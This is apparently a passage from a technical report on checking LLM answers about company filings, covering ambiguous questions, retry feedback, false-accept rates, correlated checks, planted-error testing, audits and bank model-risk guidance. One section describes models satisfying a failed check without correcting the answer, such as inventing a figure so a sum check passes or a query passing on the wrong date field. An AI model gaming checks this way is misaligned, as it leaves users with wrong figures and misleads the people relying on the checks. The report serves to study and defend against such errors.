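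Models could resolve an ambiguous question by asking the user what they mean, but they have been bad at it. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) collects 173 questions that each have two correct answers in company filings. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was 46.75 billion dollars for the whole company and 62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment, because the other segment made a large loss. Five models answered 90 to 95 percent of the questions correctly when they were given the intended reading, but the best of them answered 28.9 percent correctly when it had to find out the reading by asking a simulated user.

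The test is hard, partly because the simulated user answers only yes, no or "I don't know". People who tried 50 of the questions got 30 percent right. For Meta, the benchmark treats the segment figure as a non-expert's default reading, although most people would probably take "Meta's operating income" to mean the whole company's. Even a carefully built test can be wrong about what people usually mean, so a company should be cautious about hiding such assumptions in a fixed rule.

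### Definitions that companies choose themselves

Some measures have no single correct formula. Free cash flow usually means cash from operations minus capital expenditure. However, *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2022), SEC staff guidance on measures that depart from the national accounting rules, states that free cash flow "does not have a uniform definition". An analysis in the National Law Review found that companies also adjust it for changes in working capital, mergers, restructuring, tax, lawsuits and other items.

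Suppose Northfield generated 85.0 million dollars in cash from operations and spent 31.5 million on buildings and equipment, leaving free cash flow of 53.5 million. If it adds back the 22.0 million it paid for its relocation, it can report 75.5 million and call that free cash flow too. A program can recompute both figures and confirm that each follows its formula. If a bank's policy sets the formula, the program can also reject a figure calculated the other way. But it cannot determine whether leaving out the relocation gives a fair picture of the business.

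The SEC staff says that leaving out normal, recurring cash expenses can make a measure misleading, but whether a particular adjustment does so depends on the company's circumstances. An automated rule could flag costs that a company calls unusual every year, but a person would still have to judge whether leaving them out is misleading.

### Conditions the answer leaves out

Yadav and colleagues also tested an agent on a question from an investor who lives outside India and wants to sell a holding worth 552,835 rupees. The fund has to withhold tax on the gain, so the investor would receive only 536,350 rupees. In all ten runs, GPT-4.1 gave the correct value of the holding but did not deduct the tax, although it gave the correct tax rate when asked directly.

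This was a known weakness of that model, which Yadav and colleagues had picked because it failed in earlier trials. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the investor's details without being told to, and answered this question and a second one about tax correctly in all 20 runs.

A program can enforce a rule that any question about the proceeds of a sale requires the investor's tax residence, but someone has to write the rule first, and nobody can list in advance every condition that might change what an investor should do. Adding more caveats is not always enough either, because according to the SEC staff, a measure can be so misleading that even detailed disclosure of each adjustment would not correct it.

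### True figures and unsound conclusions

In the last kind of error, a model draws a wrong conclusion from correct numbers. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that examined when Apple's lease payments fall due. The agent called the share due after more than five years the majority, although it was 43.3 percent, and said the schedule "minimizes near-term liquidity pressure".

A fixed rule can catch part of this by checking that anything called a majority exceeds 50 percent. A similar rule would have caught an agent that calculated a change of −6 million dollars in Citibank's pension expense and then reported an increase. But a claim that Apple's leases put little pressure on its cash can't be checked from the lease figures alone or with an accounting identity, because it depends on how much cash Apple has, what else it owes and how much pressure counts as little.

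A conclusion can be wrong because the right comparison figure is missing. In one test by Yadav and colleagues, a category of funds had returned 8.2 percent and a share index 7.6 percent, and the models concluded that the funds had beaten the market. But the 7.6 percent left out dividends, which Indian regulators require such comparisons to include. With dividends, the index had returned 8.9 percent. A program can enforce this requirement because it is a written rule.

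Most conclusions have no such rule. A model might state that Northfield has $53.5 million of free cash flow to spend as it likes. The SEC staff warns against this inference because many companies have debt payments that the measure does not deduct. If Northfield had to repay $15.0 million of loans, only $38.5 million would be left. A program can do that subtraction, but only after someone has noticed that the conclusion depends on the loans.

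## Handling failed checks and measuring the errors that pass

When an output fails a check, a system can correct it with fixed code, ask the model to try again, return no answer or send the case to a person. The choice affects how many errors reach the user, because every new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
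| Repair with fixed code | Faults with only one possible correction | The code makes the wrong correction |
| Ask the model again | Faults the model can correct from the documents it has | The new answer is wrong but passes |
| Abstain | Missing evidence | The user gets no answer |
| Send to a person | Unclear questions and costly errors | Delay and expense |

If a model gives Northfield's total operating expenses as "$412.6M", fixed code can remove the symbols and compare the M with the record's scale field. A total of 421.6 is harder to repair. Changing any one of the three amounts by 9.0 million dollars would satisfy the sum check, so the model or a person has to reread the report.

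Asking the model again takes little time or money, but it does not supply missing evidence. If the system never found Northfield's FY2025 report, a retry mostly gives the model another chance to guess, so the system should look for the report or abstain. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, but they can ask what a vague question meant and judge whether an unusual accounting adjustment is fair.

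### General and specific feedback in VeriFin

Hall and colleagues tested whether VeriFin's diagnosis of a wrong answer helps a model correct it. For general feedback, they gave the model the question, the evidence and its previous answer, and asked it to revise the calculation. For specific feedback, they added details of the conflict the solver found, such as the filed values and the calculation. They counted a wrong answer as recovered only if the revision matched the reference answer and passed VeriFin.

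| Model | Questions | General feedback, one attempt | Specific feedback, one attempt | Specific feedback, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | XBRLFiling | 6.5% | 46.3% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | FinanceBench | 0.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Fin-o1 8B | XBRLFiling | 26.1% | 57.0% | 69.9% |
| Fin-o1 8B | FinanceBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | XBRLFiling | 23.1% | 40.5% | 55.6% |
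| Claude Haiku 4.5 | FinanceBench | 0.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

Specific feedback looks much better, but Hall and colleagues warn that they scored each kind of feedback on a different, unmatched subset of the rejected answers. One subset may therefore have contained easier errors. The FinanceBench groups also seem tiny. For example, 9.1 percent could be 1 answer out of 11.

Specific feedback can also contain most of the answer. For Apple's operating expenses, it could include both expense figures from the filing and the instruction to add them. A program with that information can calculate the total itself. Asking the model again is more useful when it also has to rewrite an explanation that depended on the wrong figure.

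### Fixing the error or satisfying the rule

An error message that names the failed rule shows the model where to look, but it also shows what would pass. If the message reports that Northfield's parts do not add up to 421.6, the model may reread the report and correct the total to 412.6. It may instead raise research spending from 125.5 to 134.5, which passes the sum check but leaves the record with two wrong figures instead of one.

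Models often correct the fault named in the error message. In Verma's experiment, all 475 first attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because of code fences. After one error message, 240 of the records passed, and after up to three retries, 451 passed. These results concern only the format of the output.

The retry message also has to identify the right fault, but 354 of Verma's 1,101 messages reported only a parsing error that hid a second fault.

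The evidence that models satisfy a rule without getting the answer right consists of individual cases. In one, a PV-SQL query passed because it mentioned 2023, although it applied the year to the order date instead of the shipping date. Hall and colleagues counted only revisions that matched the reference answer, so their recovery rates exclude such cases but don't show how common they are.

Specific feedback can do harm when the check itself is wrong. In the earlier example, VeriFin's planner misread the year, so only last year's figure could pass. A model that followed the feedback would replace the correct figure with last year's, and the check would accept it.

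A safer error message names the rule and the fields involved without giving the value that would pass. The program can also require a new quotation from the report for every figure the model changes. That would expose the invented 134.5, which isn't in the report. To catch the misread period, the program has to compare the planner's dates with the user's request before it sends any feedback.

### When a retry does more harm than good

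A check sometimes rejects correct answers, and a retry can spoil them. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a condition for when retrying is worthwhile. If a check flags *N* answers, let *π* be the share of them that are wrong, *R* the share of those wrong answers that a retry corrects, and *D* the share of the flagged correct answers that a retry spoils. Replacing every flagged answer changes the number of correct answers by

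*N* × [*πR* − (1 − *π*)*D*].

VeriFin's results on XBRLFiling show how much the benefit of retries depends on the model. VeriFin rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's answers, of which only 3 were wrong. Retries could correct at most those three, so they would do more harm than good if they spoiled more than three of the 37 correct answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, 482 of the 555 rejected answers were wrong, so retries could correct many more.

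In *Detection Is Not Enough*, replacing every flagged answer gained 8 correct answers on 1,319 questions. Using further evidence to choose between the old and new answers gained 15, which raised accuracy from 27.8 to 29.0 percent. Neither gain was statistically significant. The gains were small partly because the component that identified the type of error was right only 59 percent of the time on the test questions.

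### How retries let more errors through

Retries also increase the number of wrong answers that pass. Suppose a model is right on 70 percent of attempts, and a check passes every right answer and 30 percent of wrong ones. For 100 requests, the first attempt produces 70 right answers that pass, 30 × 0.3 = 9 wrong answers that pass, and 21 rejections.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for what happens with more attempts. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is right, *τ* the probability that the check passes a right answer, and *f* the probability that it passes a wrong one. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability *a* = *τp*, and it is accepted with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). With up to *n* independent attempts, the system returns a right answer with probability

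(*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ].

Replacing *a*/*s* with 1 − *a*/*s* gives the probability of a wrong answer. In this example, *a* is 0.70 and *s* is 0.79.

| Attempts allowed | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 84.7 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 87.8 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| No limit | 88.6 | 11.4 | 0 |

Unlimited retries therefore add 18.6 right answers and 2.4 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong stays at 9 / 79, or 11.4 percent. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the same formula for this share. The share does not depend on the number of attempts, but it rises as the model gets weaker.

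The share of false accepts stays constant only if all requests are equally difficult. Easy requests usually pass at once, so most retries go to hard ones, where a larger share of attempts is wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern for programs checked with unit tests, where the share of false accepts rose with the number of attempts.

The next table shows the number of wrong answers returned per 100 requests for three kinds of workload. In each, the model is right on 70 percent of first attempts, and the check is the same as before.

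| Attempts allowed | All requests equally hard | Half at 95% right, half at 45% | 70 always right, 30 never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 12.2 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 13.4 | 19.7 |
| No limit | 11.4 | 14.2 | 30.0 |

The last column assumes that the model gives a different wrong answer each time, until one passes. If it repeats the same wrong answer, a deterministic check rejects that answer every time and the number stays at 9.

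Tasks in real workloads can vary widely in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama 3 8B, an old and small model, solved mathematics problems on 27 percent of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96 percent of the problems. The measured figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

A limit of two or three attempts therefore keeps most of the benefit. The system should also record how many attempts each answer took, so that someone can check whether answers accepted after a retry are wrong more often.

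### Errors left among accepted claims

A check can catch most errors and still let too many through. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a check rejects 60 percent of the wrong claims and 2 percent of the correct ones. It accepts 40 wrong claims and 882 correct ones, so 4.3 percent of the accepted claims are wrong.

If *q* is the share of claims that are wrong, *d* the share of errors caught and *r* the share of correct claims refused, the error rate among accepted claims is

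*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)].

The same check gives very different results with better or worse models:

| Wrong before the check | Wrong among accepted claims | Correct claims among those refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 77% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 23% |
| 30% | 14.9% | 7% |

With a very accurate model, about three quarters of the claims that the checks refuse are correct. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading refused claims carefully, so a company that switches to a better model may need to make its checks less strict.

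### Two checks with the same blind spot

Two checks that each catch 60 percent of errors will both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of them only if the errors that one check misses are no harder than average for the other to catch.

For Northfield, one check could test whether the parts add up to the total, and another could search for each figure in the FY2025 report. Both would accept last year's figures, because those also add up and the report includes them for comparison. If 30 of the 100 errors are of this kind, each check must catch 60 of the other 70 to catch 60 percent of all errors. If the checks miss errors independently within those 70, about 1.4 of them get past both, and about 31 errors pass in total.

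| Checks | Wrong claims accepted | Wrong among accepted claims |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 40 | 4.3% |
| Two with independent misses | 16 | 1.8% |
| Two that both miss the same 30 errors | 31 | 3.5% |
| Two that miss exactly the same errors | 40 | 4.4% |

The table assumes that each check rejects a different, random 2 percent of the correct claims. In the last row, the second check catches no additional errors but rejects another 2 percent of the correct claims, so it makes the result slightly worse.

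In general, if the checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that passes both is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

Here that is 0.16 + 0.24*ρ*, so the 31 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64.

Language models used as judges share blind spots too. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, got past at least six of eight judges. Judges from different providers can have fewer blind spots in common, as Richardson found with SQL queries.

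Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority vote can lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. If a judge accepts each right answer with probability 0.95 and each wrong one with probability 0.60, a majority of nine votes accepts almost every right answer and 73 percent of the wrong ones. When 70 percent of answers are right, precision falls from 78.7 percent with one vote to 76.1 percent with nine. Iyengar shows that this happens whenever voting increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

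A second check is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the first. Comparing the dates of the filed facts with the requested year would catch figures mistakenly taken from the previous year, which another arithmetic rule would probably miss.

### Planting errors to test a check

A team can measure its checks by planting known errors:

1. Start with outputs that a person has confirmed against their sources.
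2. Make a copy of each one and plant a single realistic error in it.
3. Run the checks on both versions.
4. Count the missed errors and false alarms separately for each type of error.

The planted errors should include the ones most likely to pass, such as a full set of last year's figures, the wrong scale, a valid code for another company, or a join that repeats rows. FinVerBench showed that the altered figures also need the same rounding as the rest, because odd decimals may otherwise reveal them.

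Results for each type of error matter because the overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors. A sum check that catches all swapped digits but no wrong years will catch 90 percent of the errors in a test with 90 swaps and 10 wrong years. If 60 percent of the errors in real use are wrong years and the rest are swaps, the same check will catch only 40 percent of all errors.

Recording each check's result for every planted error also shows which kinds of error all the checks miss.

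Planted errors can also test human reviewers. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors (60%) and 12 real ones, the data probably contained about 20 real errors (12 / 0.6), of which they missed about 8. This estimate assumes the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. The team must remove every planted error before anyone uses the data.

### Auditing accepted outputs

Planted errors reveal only the kinds of failure that someone thought of. To find others, people have to compare a random sample of accepted outputs with the sources.

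An audit that finds no errors does not prove that there are none. With *n* independent outputs and no errors found, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3.7 / *n*. This is the same calculation that gave the lower limits for VeriFin's precision.

| Accepted outputs audited, no errors found | Upper limit of the error rate |
|---|---|
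| 30 | 11.6% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

Small audits can mislead. If 4.3 percent of accepted claims are wrong, a random sample of 30 contains no errors about one time in four. Outputs from the same report often share a mistake, so 100 outputs from five reports provide less evidence than 100 outputs that each come from a different report.

Reviewers also need to audit accepted outputs to estimate what share of errors a check catches in real use. In the example with 1,000 claims, they would find 60 errors among the 78 refused claims. If they also audit 100 of the 922 accepted claims and find 4 errors, they would estimate about 37 errors among all accepted claims. The check then seems to catch 60 of 97 errors, or 62 percent. But the 95 percent interval for 4 errors in 100 runs from 1.1 to 9.9 percent, so the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 86 percent.

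Auditors checking a program that classifies failures should not see its labels before choosing their own. Verma tested such a program by labelling two samples of failed records by hand, and agreed with it on 140 of 144 records (97 percent) when its label was visible and 69 of 100 when it was hidden. The visible label may not explain the whole gap, because the samples differed in other ways and Verma had help from a language model only on the first.

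But the blind labels were not more accurate. Verma checked the 31 disagreements against the stored error records and outputs and found no mistakes by the program. In 18 of them, Verma had been unable to confirm by eye that a text was too long. Auditors should therefore work blind at first, then settle disagreements by checking the evidence.

### When to test again

A new model can fail in new ways. In Verma's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never put its JSON in a code fence in 502 attempts, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 41 of 313. A new model can also make an unchanged check less effective. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs from more capable models than from less capable ones.

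The types of error can also change with the schema or the data. After Verma raised the length limits for Claude Sonnet 4.6, pattern errors became its most common fault. Claude Sonnet 5's overall failure rate was about 21 percent on both general-knowledge questions and questions about company filings, but code fences accounted for 81 percent of the failures on the first set and only 25 percent on the second.

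Learned checkers are especially likely to do worse on new data. Richardson trained several models to judge SQL queries, and they reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training but about 0.66 on new ones. GPT-4o, used as a judge without extra training, scored 0.71 on the new databases, with the results averaged in the same way.

A company should keep a fixed set of test cases and run it after every change to the model, prompt, schema, rules or data source. It should also run the set on a schedule, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Whenever an error passes the checks, the company should add that case to the set.

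### Trading coverage for precision

Some checkers produce a score instead of a simple verdict. The user then chooses a threshold, and the system abstains on any output that scores below it. In this made-up example, 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong:

| Score | Claims | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 600 | 6 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 250 | 24 |
| Below 0.7 | 150 | 70 |

At a threshold of 0.9, coverage is 60 percent and accepted-claim precision is 99 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises coverage to 85 percent and reduces precision to 96.5 percent.

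The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. If a review costs 5 dollars and an undetected error costs 100, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 5 percent, provided the reviewer would find it. The middle group has an error rate of 9.6 percent, so a person should review its outputs, even though the top two groups together average only 3.5 percent.

A system that uses a weak model may have to abstain on most requests to reach useful precision. In Richardson's test, GPT-4o-mini's queries were wrong for 55 percent of the questions. Richardson combined the scores of two judges and used half of the questions to choose a threshold aimed at an error rate of at most 30 percent. On the other half, the system answered 27 percent of the questions, and 24 percent of those answers were wrong.

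A better score lets a system answer more questions at the same error rate. At a target error rate of 20 percent, the system answered 21 percent of the questions using scores from a small classifier trained on the same databases, 9 percent using GPT-4o as a judge, and only 1 percent using agreement among repeated samples.

Fixed checks that abstain because evidence is missing have no such threshold. They cover more cases when the system finds more evidence or matches the evidence it already has to the right financial concepts. Some of VeriFin's abstentions required this matching.

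### What bank supervisors expect

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The new text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the central bank issued with two other regulators. They describe three parts of validation:

- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers assess the model's design, assumptions, data and tests.
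- **Outcomes analysis:** the bank compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change.

Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If a bank needs the model sooner, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing to get it changed. The regulators also advise banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, because this overlap creates shared blind spots.

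The guidance does not set enforceable standards, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as deterministic rule-based software that does not rely on statistical, economic or financial theory. It therefore covers neither a language model that extracts figures nor a simple program that checks their sum. The regulators leave each bank to determine suitable controls for such tools through its own risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, mentions plans to ask for information on how banks use AI,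 including generative and agentic AI.

On 4 November 2026 the same office announced a framework for its bank examiners in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term "super intelligence" follows a recent executive order and covers what the office previously called artificial intelligence. In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. It notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

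The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the OCC framework's advice on validation in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may find some principles of model risk management useful for generative AI, but may need to adapt how often and how independently they test it, depending on factors such as how much its outputs vary and whether an outside provider keeps updating the model. Monitoring may cover rare failures that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no new requirements for banks but shows what examiners may consider.
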